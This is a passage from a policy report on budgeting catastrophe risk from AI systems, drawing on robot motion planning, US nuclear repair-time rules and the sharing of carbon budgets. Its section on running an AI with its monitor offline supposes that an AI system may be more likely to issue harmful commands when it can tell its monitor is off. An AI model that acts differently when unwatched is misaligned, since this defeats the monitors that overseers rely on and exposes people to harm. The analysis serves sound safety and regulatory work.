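Besides reviewing releases, the company has to decide how much of its 1 in 1,000 budget to use in each year of operation. An equal split of 2 in 10,000 a year is the obvious default, but it is wasteful if the system is much more useful or dangerous in some years than in others.

### Planning under a limit for the whole mission

Engineers who plan routes for robots face the same choice. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a racing driver who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a wall during the whole race. The car never follows its planned path exactly, so the driver keeps a safety margin from the walls. A good driver keeps this margin wide on the straights and narrow at the corner, because driving close to the wall saves time only at the corner.

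To calculate the margins, a planner divides the race into short time steps and gives each step a share of the limit. The planner relies on the union bound, so the shares can't add up to more than the limit. A smaller share requires a wider margin. Once the margins are fixed, ordinary route-planning software can look for the fastest path that stays outside them.

Spacecraft operators also set limits for a whole phase of a mission. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, operators checked the probability of a safe landing to decide whether to correct each rover's course (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014, *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*). The minimum acceptable probability was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so operators accepted risks of up to 9% and 4%, which are 90 and 40 times the example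 budget. *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* (Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram) puts a rover's landing and its later drive under a single limit, so a planner can accept a riskier landing in return for a shorter drive.

The union bound itself wastes little of a small limit, as Ono and colleagues note, but an unsuitable split can waste far more.

### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams improve the split by repeating a short procedure:

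1. Give every step an equal share.
2. Find the best plan that keeps every step within its share.
3. Calculate the actual risk at each step. Where it is below the share, move the share most of the way down to it.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the plan is right at its limit.
5. Plan again, and stop when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose the example company expects few customers in the first three years, so its best plan is to run a risk of only 1 in 10,000 in each. In the last two years, demand is high and the limit holds the company back. If each share that isn't fully used moves 70% of the way to the actual risk, the shares change as follows.

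| Round | Years 1 to 3, each per 10,000 | Years 4 and 5, each per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 |
| After one round | 1.3 | 3.05 |
| After two rounds | 1.09 | 3.37 |
| Eventually | 1 | 3.5 |

The total is 10 in 10,000 throughout, but the company can serve more customers when they want the system most.

Ono and Williams tested the procedure in a simulation of an underwater vehicle mapping the seafloor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to travel as low as possible with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. An older method that spreads risk evenly over the 20 steps produced a plan with a collision risk below 1 in 100,000, leaving almost the whole budget unused. The new procedure's plan had a 3.7% risk and reduced the vehicle's average height above the seafloor by 44%. Some of that gain probably comes from replacing the older method's cruder bound. *Covariance Steering with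 Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares the two ways of splitting risk with everything else unchanged. With a limit of 3%, the equal split left the true risk far below the limit, while the iterative split brought it close to 3%.

No round can make the plan worse, but the procedure may stop before it reaches the best split. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a second paper from 2008, the procedure did at least as well as two slower standard methods on most of 237 random problems.

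The procedure also needs accurate risk estimates. The vehicle's planners can calculate them because they assume a known distribution of tides and currents, but an AI company has no such distribution. If the true risk in each of the first three years were 2 in 10,000 instead of 1, the final split in the table would produce a total of 13 in 10,000, whereas the equal split would still meet the budget. The unused risk in an equal split protects the company against estimates that are too low, although it is wasted if the estimates are right.

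As a simple option for CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju divide the allowed chance of exceeding any component's limit equally among the three components and all time steps. They note that this may not be efficient and that developers can vary the shares when they have better information.

### The accounting after survival

Suppose the company has run for some time without a catastrophe. Let B be the total budget, s the probability of catastrophe it has already run, and q the probability it may still run from now on. A catastrophe could have happened in the past, with probability s, or could happen later, which requires surviving the past first. The total is therefore s + (1 − s) × q. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) uses the same rule to add up risk along a self-driving car's route. Keeping the total within B requires

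q ≤ (B − s) ÷ (1 − s).

If the company ran a risk of 6 in 10,000 in its first year, it has 4 in 9,994 left, or about 4.002 in 10,000. Subtraction is therefore accurate enough for small budgets, but not for large ones. If the budget is 50% and the company has already run a 30% risk, it has 20 ÷ 70 left, or about 29%, whereas subtraction gives 20%.

The 6 in 10,000 still counts against the catastrophe budget even if the system survives. Survival is also weak evidence that the system was safer than expected. Suppose the company thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After five years without a catastrophe, it should still give the higher figure a probability of 48.8%.

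When s reaches B, the company has to stop, and stopping may itself be risky. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), a robot subtracts the risk of each action from its budget and switches to a contingency plan if too little remains for normal planning. The contingency plan has to reach a safe state within what is left. An AI company would likewise need to reserve enough of its risk budget to withdraw the system, for example from a hospital that depends on it. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it, so it would have to count the risk of all future use before release.

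### Lifetime budgets and renewed budgets

A regulator might instead allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in every new period. The sum of these allowances then grows without limit, and the probability of at least one catastrophe approaches certainty, even though each allowance looks as cautious as the last.

| Periods, each with a fresh 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
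| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |

If a company released a new model every three months and gave each one a fresh budget, the total allowed risk would reach 2% in five years, twenty times the example budget.

The regulator approved the deployment on the understanding that the whole five years carried a risk of 1 in 1,000. If every safe year restores the allowance, that figure was false from the start. The argument for renewing the allowance each year is still reasonable, because past risk no longer matters to the decision and a company that has survived has as much to gain and lose from the next year as it had from the first. A regulator who wants to judge each year separately can limit the annual rate instead, but should then state the total risk it adds up to.

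A lifetime budget can cover a system with no planned end only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk were 5 in 10,000 in the first year and halved every year, the total would never exceed 10 in 10,000. If it fell by only 10% a year, the first year's risk could be no higher than 1 in 10,000 to stay within the same total.

### Waiting for the hazard to fall

The case for waiting is that safety research can produce such a decline. The economist Li Gan has built several models around this idea. In one, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

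Suppose full use of the example system carries a risk of 10 in 10,000 in the first year, and research multiplies that risk by 0.36 every year. The five annual risks would be 10, 3.6, 1.3, 0.47 and 0.17 in 10,000, about 15.5 in total. If the company delayed full use by a year, the other four years would add up to only 5.5 in 10,000. The remaining 4.5 of its budget of 10 in 10,000 would allow a limited launch in the first year, at about 45% of full use. However, if each year's upgrade tripled the hazard, it would cancel the progress from research, because 3 × 0.36 is 1.08.

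The right length of the wait depends on how quickly research reduces the hazard. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that superintelligence should arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

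Delaying one activity may barely delay the danger. Lifland estimates that delaying one of the AI company Anthropic's training runs by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months.

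### The costs of delay

Waiting has costs that a catastrophe budget leaves out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a successful superintelligence might save. Suppose that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that AI could extend this to 1,400 by curing aging. Launching at once would then increase their life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfied

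(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

When safety improves over time in Bostrom's model, some delay is often best, but usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. These results are based only on the interests of people alive now. Extinction is a much greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could then be worthwhile.

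Delay can also increase the risk of catastrophe from other causes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the safety gained by waiting against dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a superintelligent system might help prevent. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly background risk. If another year of work raised that chance from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of about 1.1%, waiting would make sense only if the background risk were below about 1.1% a year.

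If a system already meets the example budget, waiting a year can reduce the probability that it causes a catastrophe by at most 1 in 1,000, even if the wait makes it perfectly safe. If the system would have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing some other catastrophe during that year, waiting would increase the total risk. A regulator who looked only at the system's own budget would miss that increase.

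In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about technology in general. If some technology is already dangerous, the technological growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero. One reason, given in their 2024 version, is that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. Ten years at a level with an annual risk of 1% carry a total risk of 9.6%, while five years carry 4.9%. Faster progress reduces only the risk that depends on time, so it does not avoid danger that comes from the step to a new technology.

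### Gan's model of early safety work

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes both kinds of danger and asks when a company should do its safety research. The model follows one AI company for 18 months, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Its hazard at any moment is

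λ = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly risk of having a model of the current capability, k is the risk per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on. H is the total hazard over the 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

At first the company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. With these shares, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

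| Safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% of computing power throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

The last two plans cost customers the same, and neither delays new capabilities, so the improvement from 57.7% to 51% comes entirely from doing safety research earlier. If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the front-loaded plan reduces it to 14%. H falls by almost half in both cases.

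Early research works better in the model because its results protect against all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less when a given share of computing power goes to research at the start, because the company's computing power doubles every six months and its models improve. To reverse the advantage of early research, the productivity of safety research would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development.

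*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also considers putting all computing power into safety research before developing stronger models. Because computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts development a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. One version of this plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, which is all of the value from the first two years.

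These figures depend heavily on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured in terms of hazard. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If productivity were less than about a sixth of that, slowing capability research would increase the total hazard, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models without learning enough to offset the added risk. The main model also assumes that safety knowledge never becomes outdated and that no rival reacts.

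The most important assumption for a deployed system is that the danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because the final AI helps make its successors safe. When Gan lets the danger continue, a constant plan with the same limit on customers' losses leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. A company that expects to keep running its system therefore needs the remaining hazard to keep falling for as long as the system operates, so it cannot rely on early safety work alone.

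## Limits on the rate of risk and on temporary increases, as in nuclear plants

Planning the risk over a system's whole life requires forecasting the hazard years ahead. Operators of American nuclear plants instead compare each reactor's yearly risk with a guideline, and they get a separate allowance for short periods when the risk rises, usually because equipment has broken or needs maintenance. The limits do not include a total for the reactor's life.

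### The limit on yearly risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures risk mainly by core damage frequency, the estimated yearly rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor. Core damage harms the public only if radioactive material escapes, so a second guideline limits large early releases to 1 in 100,000 per year. Both come from NRC's broader safety goals, which treat a reactor's risk to the public as acceptable if it is at most about 0.1% of the other risks people face.

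The guidelines matter most when an operator asks to change a plant permanently, for example by testing a pump less often. The NRC will consider an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year without asking for the plant's total core damage frequency, unless there are signs that the total is well above the guideline. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, the operator has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. Each limit is ten times lower for large early releases.

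These boundaries are approximate, and NRC reviews a request more closely the nearer it comes to one. Even if the calculated risk is low enough, the plant has to keep its layers of backup and its safety margins, and the operator has to monitor the effects of the change. NRC says it could in theory have allowed larger increases and still protected the public adequately. It allowed only small ones because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

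A limit on the rate of risk doesn't limit the total, which grows the longer a reactor runs. If the calculated rate is right, a reactor running exactly at the guideline would have a 0.4% chance of core damage over 40 years and a 0.8% chance over 80.

### How long equipment may stay out of service

A reactor's license lists the equipment that must work and how long the operator may take to repair each item if it fails. If one of two backup pumps fails, the operator might have seven days to fix it before having to shut down the reactor. These time limits are fixed, regardless of what else is broken. They can also force a shutdown when the added risk is small, even though shutting down itself disturbs the plant.

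Many operators can now calculate a longer repair time from the risk. This "risk-informed completion time" comes from NEI 06-09, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry group. In a 2006 draft, NEI described the method as a logical extension of NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guidance on maintenance. The NRC's advice on changing repair times is in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.177.

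The allowance appears in the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving the method at individual plants. Each extended repair may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage and a 1 in a million chance of a large early release. The template describes both these figures and the limits in the 2011 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.177 as consistent with revision 4A of NUMARC 93-01.

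When the pump fails, engineers mark it as unavailable in a computer model of the plant, and the model recalculates the core damage frequency. Suppose the rate goes from 0.5 in 10,000 per year to 2.5 in 10,000, a rise of 2 in 10,000. The permitted time is the allowance divided by the rise:

0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 per year = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

The operator does the same calculation for large early releases and uses the shorter of the two times. The repair may never take more than 30 days, however small the rise in risk. The operator must also take precautions, such as postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair, once the added risk reaches a tenth of the allowance or the operator expects it to.

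| Rise in core damage rate, per year | Allowance ÷ rise | Permitted time | Precautions due after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 year | 30 days | Not reached in 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 days | 30 days | 3.7 days |
| 2 in 10,000 | 18 days | 18 days | 1.8 days |
| 5 in 10,000 | 7.3 days | 7.3 days | 18 hours |

The method can only lengthen the fixed time. If the calculation gave five days, the operator could still take the original seven.

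A second failure shortens the time allowed. Suppose a generator fails on the tenth day and raises the total increase in risk to 8 in 10,000 per year. The operator has at most 12 hours to recalculate. The first ten days used about 55% of the 1 in 100,000 allowance, and at the new rate the remaining 45% lasts two more days. The operator has to finish work on the pump by day 12 instead of day 18, or start shutting down.

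The NRC adds two limits that do not depend on time. Operators may not choose to enter a state in which the core damage rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the guideline, even for an hour. They also cannot use the method when a system has lost its function entirely. If both backup pumps were broken, for example, operators could not rely on a calculation showing that the risk was acceptable for a few days.

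When one pump fails unexpectedly, the second may also have the same fault. In 2007 NRC staff saw no need to adjust the permitted time for that possibility, because operators already had to investigate it. Under the current program, operators who have not finished investigating when the fixed time runs out must either include the added risk in the calculation or take extra precautions to protect the remaining equipment.

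### Small rises that add up

Every extended repair gets its own allowance. Ten of them in a year could add up to 1 in 10,000, which is as much as the guideline permits from all causes. NEI 06-09 therefore requires a periodic check that the risk from running past the fixed times stays below 1 in 100,000 per year, and that the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. In the pump example without the second failure, the 11 days after the first seven add about 0.6 in 100,000, so the operator could do this once a year but not twice. However, the check covers past operation, so a plant may already have exceeded a limit by the time the check is done.

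Permanent changes can build up too. Twenty changes that each add 0.9 in a million per year would add up to 18 in a million per year, more than NRC would normally consider in a single request. NRC therefore asks operators to track the combined effect and to report any approved or pending changes that are not yet in the plant model. It admits that interactions between changes are sometimes hard to model.

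Before NRC approved the method, George Apostolakis, who chaired a subcommittee of NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, asked whether the two ways of counting risk were consistent (*Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk*, 2007). Regulatory Guide 1.174 counts how far permanent changes have moved a plant's risk from its baseline, while NEI 06-09 counts the risk from each temporary extension. An operator can keep both figures small and still have a combined increase larger than either one.

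### Adoption and reviews

Most American reactors now have permission to use the method. By the end of September 2025, operators had applied to use it at 71 reactors and NRC had approved 65, according to NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Those 65 are about two-thirds of the 95 operating reactors that Davies (2026) counts in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*. The approvals do not show how often operators use the longer times.

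The NRC audited the first applicant, the South Texas Project, and found its program adequate overall. But the plant model did not fully cover some equipment on the operator's list, so the operator had to improve the model before including that equipment. The operator's uncertainty analysis was also unfinished. In November 2016 the NRC stopped approving the standard version of the application because reviews of individual plants had raised concerns. The industry submitted a revised version in 2018.

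These limits may change because a 2025 executive order requires the NRC to overhaul its rules by November 23, 2026. NRC officials said in March that they were on target to meet that deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026).

### Running an AI system with its monitor offline

An AI company also has to repair its safeguards while the system is in use. In the fault tree for the example deployment, the AI has a 2 in 100 chance of issuing a harmful command over five years, or 4 in 1,000 per year. The monitor and the shutdown system together reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe to 2 in 10,000. With the monitor offline, nothing detects a harmful command, and the yearly risk rises to 4 in 1,000. If the company applied the nuclear allowance of 1 in 100,000, it could run the system without the monitor for about 23 hours.

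A nuclear operator would not be allowed even that, because nothing would be left to do the monitor's job. The company would have to stop the AI or have a standby monitor ready. A simple standby that missed 20 in 100 harmful commands would limit the yearly risk to 8.8 in 10,000, a rise of 6.8 in 10,000. The company would then have a little over five days to repair the main monitor.

The allowances also have to come out of the lifetime budget. The example system uses its whole budget of 1 in 1,000 in normal operation, so it has no room for outages. If the company expected ten outages in five years, each using the full allowance, it would have to reserve 1 in 10,000 for them, which would lower its limit for normal operation from 2 in 10,000 per year to 1.8 in 10,000.

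In a power plant, repairing a pump does not make a generator more likely to fail, except through some physical connection. But an AI system that can tell when its main monitor is off might be more likely to issue a harmful command during the outage. If it were ten times as likely, the five days would shrink to about ten hours.

### Testing a new model inside the company

Internal tests of a new model temporarily increase risk, and the company plans them in advance. Nuclear operators have to calculate the new risk before they begin a planned change. If an AI company estimated that a test would add risk at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, the same allowance would permit less than four days of testing. To test for 30 days, the company would have to reduce the added rate to about 1.2 in 10,000 per year, perhaps by cutting the model off from the internet.

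If the company tested a new model every month and used the full allowance each time, the tests would add 1.2 in 10,000 to its yearly risk, which is 60% of an equal yearly share of the example budget. Increases that regular are effectively permanent, so the company should count them as part of its normal risk.

The harder problem is estimating the risk. Before nuclear engineers take a pump out of service, they know the plant's equipment and have failure records for it. A company tests a new model partly because it doesn't know how the model behaves, so its estimate is least reliable just before the test, when it has to decide how long the test may last. A short fixed limit for the first stage of testing would be safer than one calculated from that estimate.

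### A cap of 1% a month

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting the rate of risk from AI directly, for example with a rule that companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". This is the most ambitious of its several proposals for slowing the development of the most advanced AI in the United States. The simpler ones restrict how companies use their computing power or which models they may use for AI research.

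Several outside organizations would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would have the same access as the company's employees. They would have to estimate the risk in advance, because nobody could correct the limit after an irreversible failure.

The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. AI Futures Project starts from the same 18 months and 75% risk of losing control as Gan's model, and supposes that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. A total risk of 40% spread over three companies and 18 months is about 0.95% per company per month.

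The table gives the totals if every company runs exactly at the cap and the companies' risks are independent.

| Time at 1% per month | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |
| 5 years | 45% | 84% |

The five-year figures show how much the total risk depends on duration, but they are not a forecast of what the proposal's supporters would accept, since it concerns a short and unusually dangerous period. AI Futures Project estimates that American regulation alone could gain at most about a year. If the period grew from 18 months to 30 and the cap stayed at 1% per month, three companies at the cap would reach a total of 60% instead of the intended 40%. Keeping the total at 40% would require the regulator to lower the average to about 0.57% per month.

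AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold of 1% a month "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour. At 1% a month, a company would use up the example budget of 1 in 1,000 in three days. The defense is that the alternative might be worse, since rapid progress could make even a 1% limit very hard to meet.

A monthly cap also doesn't limit how the risk is spread within the month. A company could incur the whole 1% in one afternoon by testing a dangerous model without safeguards. The nuclear rules prevent the equivalent by capping the current rate of risk, and an AI rule would need a similar limit.

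### Keeping the risk model current

All of these limits depend on an accurate, up-to-date model of the risk. In a nuclear plant, the operator is responsible for the model, which has to represent the plant as built and operated, and outside experts review it. The South Texas operator had calculated the risk for about 20,000 combinations of equipment outages in advance, and a risk engineer was available at all hours to calculate any that were missing.

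Under NRC's *Inspection Manual*, inspectors also estimate how much risk an operator overlooked when it calculated a repair time. If the true rise in risk from the pump were 6 in 10,000 per year instead of 2 in 10,000, the 18 days would add a risk of 3 in 100,000, and the operator would have overlooked two-thirds of it.

Touzet and colleagues say that governments still have to settle, among other questions, who builds the risk model for AI and who audits it. They sketch one arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with fixed thresholds. AI Futures Project would have outsiders make the estimates. Outsiders have less reason to understate the risk, although AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure them. But assessors who report once a month cannot decide what to do when a monitor fails at night. The company would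 need its own model for that, just as nuclear operators have theirs, and the assessors would need enough access to check it.

The company would also have much more to update, because a new AI model, tool or group of users can alter the risk within a day, while a plant's equipment changes slowly. Each time it got new test results, somebody would have to work out how a higher score changes the chance of catastrophe, because capability scores measure a source of risk, not the probability or size of the harm, as Touzet and colleagues point out. AI Futures Project notes that an existing outside assessment of AI companies, by the evaluator METR, gives no numerical risk estimates.

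NRC staff considered replacing fixed repair times entirely with calculated ones. They decided against it in 2007, partly because an operator might discover a fault in the risk model and would then need another rule to follow immediately. An AI company would probably find such faults more often than a nuclear operator. It could set fixed limits in advance, such as one hour for running on a standby monitor, and allow longer only while the company and its assessors still trusted the calculation.

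## Sharing one budget among developers and countries, as with carbon

A limit on each reactor or each AI system does not limit the total. If all 95 American reactors ran exactly at the guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of core damage at one or more of them would be nearly 1% a year. Similarly, if ten AI developers each use the example budget of 1 in 1,000 and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years is

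1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.996%,

or almost 1 in 100. To keep the total at 1 in 1,000, each developer would have to stay within about 1 in 10,000, and that share would have to shrink whenever another developer arrived.

The total is lower if the developers tend to fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, lists causes that could affect many developers at once, such as poisoned training data and prompts that defeat every model's safeguards. If one such cause were the only route to catastrophe and always affected all ten systems, the total would be 1 in 1,000. The sum of the ten risks is a safe upper limit only if each developer's figure includes dangers that come from the others, such as pressure to release a model early because a rival has.

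### The remaining carbon budget

Climate policy has the longest experience of sharing one limit among many actors. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so scientists can estimate how much more the world can emit before warming reaches a given level. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels at 150 billion tonnes. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years.

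The size of the budget depends on the temperature limit and the accepted chance of exceeding it. At the start of 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. IGCC, an annual update on the state of the climate, gave 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C from the same date. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), that figure gives a 50% chance of staying below the limit, and for an 83% chance the budget is 30 billion tonnes. IGCC's estimate was the same a year earlier, even though the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because scientists revised their estimate of human-caused warming.

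### Four rules for dividing it

Grandfathering gives each country a share in proportion to its recent emissions. China produces 32% of fossil emissions, so it would get about 48 billion of the 150 billion tonnes, enough for almost four years at its current rate. The rule avoids sudden disruption, but it gives the largest shares to the countries that have polluted the most.

Under equal shares per person, China would get about 26 billion tonnes, because it has about 17% of the world's people. That would last only about two years.

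A third rule counts cumulative responsibility. It adds the world's past emissions since some starting year to the remaining budget, divides the sum equally per person, and subtracts what each country has already emitted:

share = fraction of world population × (past world emissions + remaining budget) − the country's past emissions.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people but has produced roughly a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide. Its share is therefore negative, and it could make up the shortfall only by removing carbon from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere.

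The fourth rule, ability to pay, requires more of rich countries because they can afford it. In one set of modeled pathways, a rule based on national capacity would require the United States to remove about 7.0 billion tonnes a year more than it emits by 2100. Equal shares per person would require it to remove 6.3 billion more.

Nobody can settle the choice among these rules by measurement. Climate Action Tracker, which rates national pledges, avoids choosing by giving equal weight to seven categories of fair-share study, according to IGSD's *Fair Share Memo* (2023).

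### What countries did instead

The Paris Agreement of 2015 adopted none of these rules. Each country decides its own pledge, and the combined pledges are too small to meet the goal. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment of the gap. If every country kept its pledge, global emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least requires a 45% cut. If carbon dioxide emissions fell in line with the pledges, the world would emit more than 350 billion tonnes from 2027 to 2035, over twice the remaining budget.

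Courts have begun to limit this freedom. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that countries do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges, and that the pledges together must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. It also said that the standard for judging a pledge varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. This favors the rules based on responsibility and ability to pay, but the court did not provide a formula or assign any country a number of tonnes.

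If analysts recalculate shares each year from current emissions, they also allow delay, because a country that has failed to cut gets a later starting point. Utrecht University's *Countries’ carbon budget math is broken* describes a method that avoids this delay. The study behind it finds that the G7 countries, Russia and China in particular need to do more.

### How far risk resembles carbon

A government can calculate most of a country's fossil emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody can directly measure a probability of catastrophe. A company that has to stay within its share of the budget also has a reason to underestimate its risk. A regulator could check the company's estimate, but only against another judgment.

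Tonnes of carbon add up exactly and small probabilities almost exactly, so the arithmetic of sharing a carbon budget also works well for a catastrophe budget. Assigning the risk to particular developers is harder. Suppose a terrorist could get the same help from any of five AI models, and having at least one of them available raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 10,000. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, so if each developer is assigned only the risk that its withdrawal would remove, all five have used none of their shares. If the regulator instead assigns each developer the risk its model would add if it were the only one available, the total is 25 in 10,000. Assigning each developer 1 in 10,000 gives the right total, but the developers would have to accept that convention in advance.

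*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a company should measure its added risk against a world that already contains its rivals' systems. It warns that if companies take into account the risk they expect from rivals, they could all become reckless because each expects the others to be.

Carbon emissions do harm gradually, and countries that exceed their budgets can later undo some of the excess. In UNEP's lowest path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines as countries remove carbon from the air. Nobody could undo an AI catastrophe that ended civilization. Exceeding the budget is also easy to miss before a catastrophe happens. A company whose share was a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe could run ten times that risk and still have a 99% chance of causing none, so a regulator has to penalize it for its estimated risk rather than for actual harm.

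A developer's caution also lowers the total risk less when others are reckless, because one catastrophe could end everything. Suppose the others have a combined risk of 40%, independent of the developer's own. If the developer cuts its own risk by 1 in 1,000, the total falls by only 0.6 in 1,000, because in 40% of the cases where it avoids causing a catastrophe, the others cause one anyway.

Carbon emissions and AI both benefit some people while endangering others, but the imbalance is greater for AI. Almost every country emits carbon and so has something to bargain with, but only a few countries have leading AI developers. If everyone on Earth had an equal claim to a budget of 10 in 10,000, Americans would start with about 0.4 in 10,000, and American companies would have to buy most of what they used from people abroad. Those people might reasonably refuse to sell, because the payment would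 not protect them.

### The four rules applied to five developers

Suppose a regulator limits five developers to a combined risk of 10 in 10,000 over the next five years. Together they have already run another 10 in 10,000 in the past, but E, the newest, has run none. All the figures are invented.

| Developer | Share of users | Risk already run, per 10,000 | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | $100 billion |
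| B | 10% | 3 | $50 billion |
| C | 20% | 2 | $20 billion |
| D | 15% | 1 | $10 billion |
| E | 5% | 0 | $5 billion |

The closest equivalent of a country's population is a company's number of users. For ability to pay, the simplest version makes each share inversely proportional to revenue. The rules then give these shares, per 10,000:

| Developer | Past risk | Equal per user | Cumulative responsibility | Ability to pay |
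|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| D | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.3 |

Sharing the budget by past risk gives B three times as much as sharing it by number of users, and gives E nothing. Developers who knew this rule was coming would also have a reason to take or report more risk beforehand.

The cumulative rule leaves B with a negative share. A country that has emitted too much carbon can remove some, but B cannot have a negative risk. Even if B shut down, the other four shares would add up to 11 in 10,000, so the regulator would have to cut each of them by about 9%.

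Dividing the budget by ability to pay gives the strangest result, because more than half goes to the company with the least money to spend on safety. In climate policy, the same principle protects poor countries that need energy to develop.

Equal shares per user seem the easiest of the four to defend, because the risk a company is allowed grows with the number of people who benefit. But a company could enlarge its share by signing up millions of users for a harmless free service, then apply the extra allowance to a dangerous model that few of them use.

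### Trading shares and admitting newcomers

The initial division matters less for efficiency if developers can trade allowances. Suppose B has to cut its risk by 1 in 10,000 to stay within its share, which would cost $3 billion, while D could make the same cut for $0.5 billion. If D makes the cut and sells the freed allowance to B for $1 billion, B saves $2 billion, D gains $0.5 billion, and the total risk is the same as if B had made the cut itself.

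That is true only if D's risk really falls. If D's new safeguard does nothing and the assessors miss it, B still runs the extra risk and the total rises to 11 in 10,000. Trading also removes the protection that unused shares give against such mistakes.

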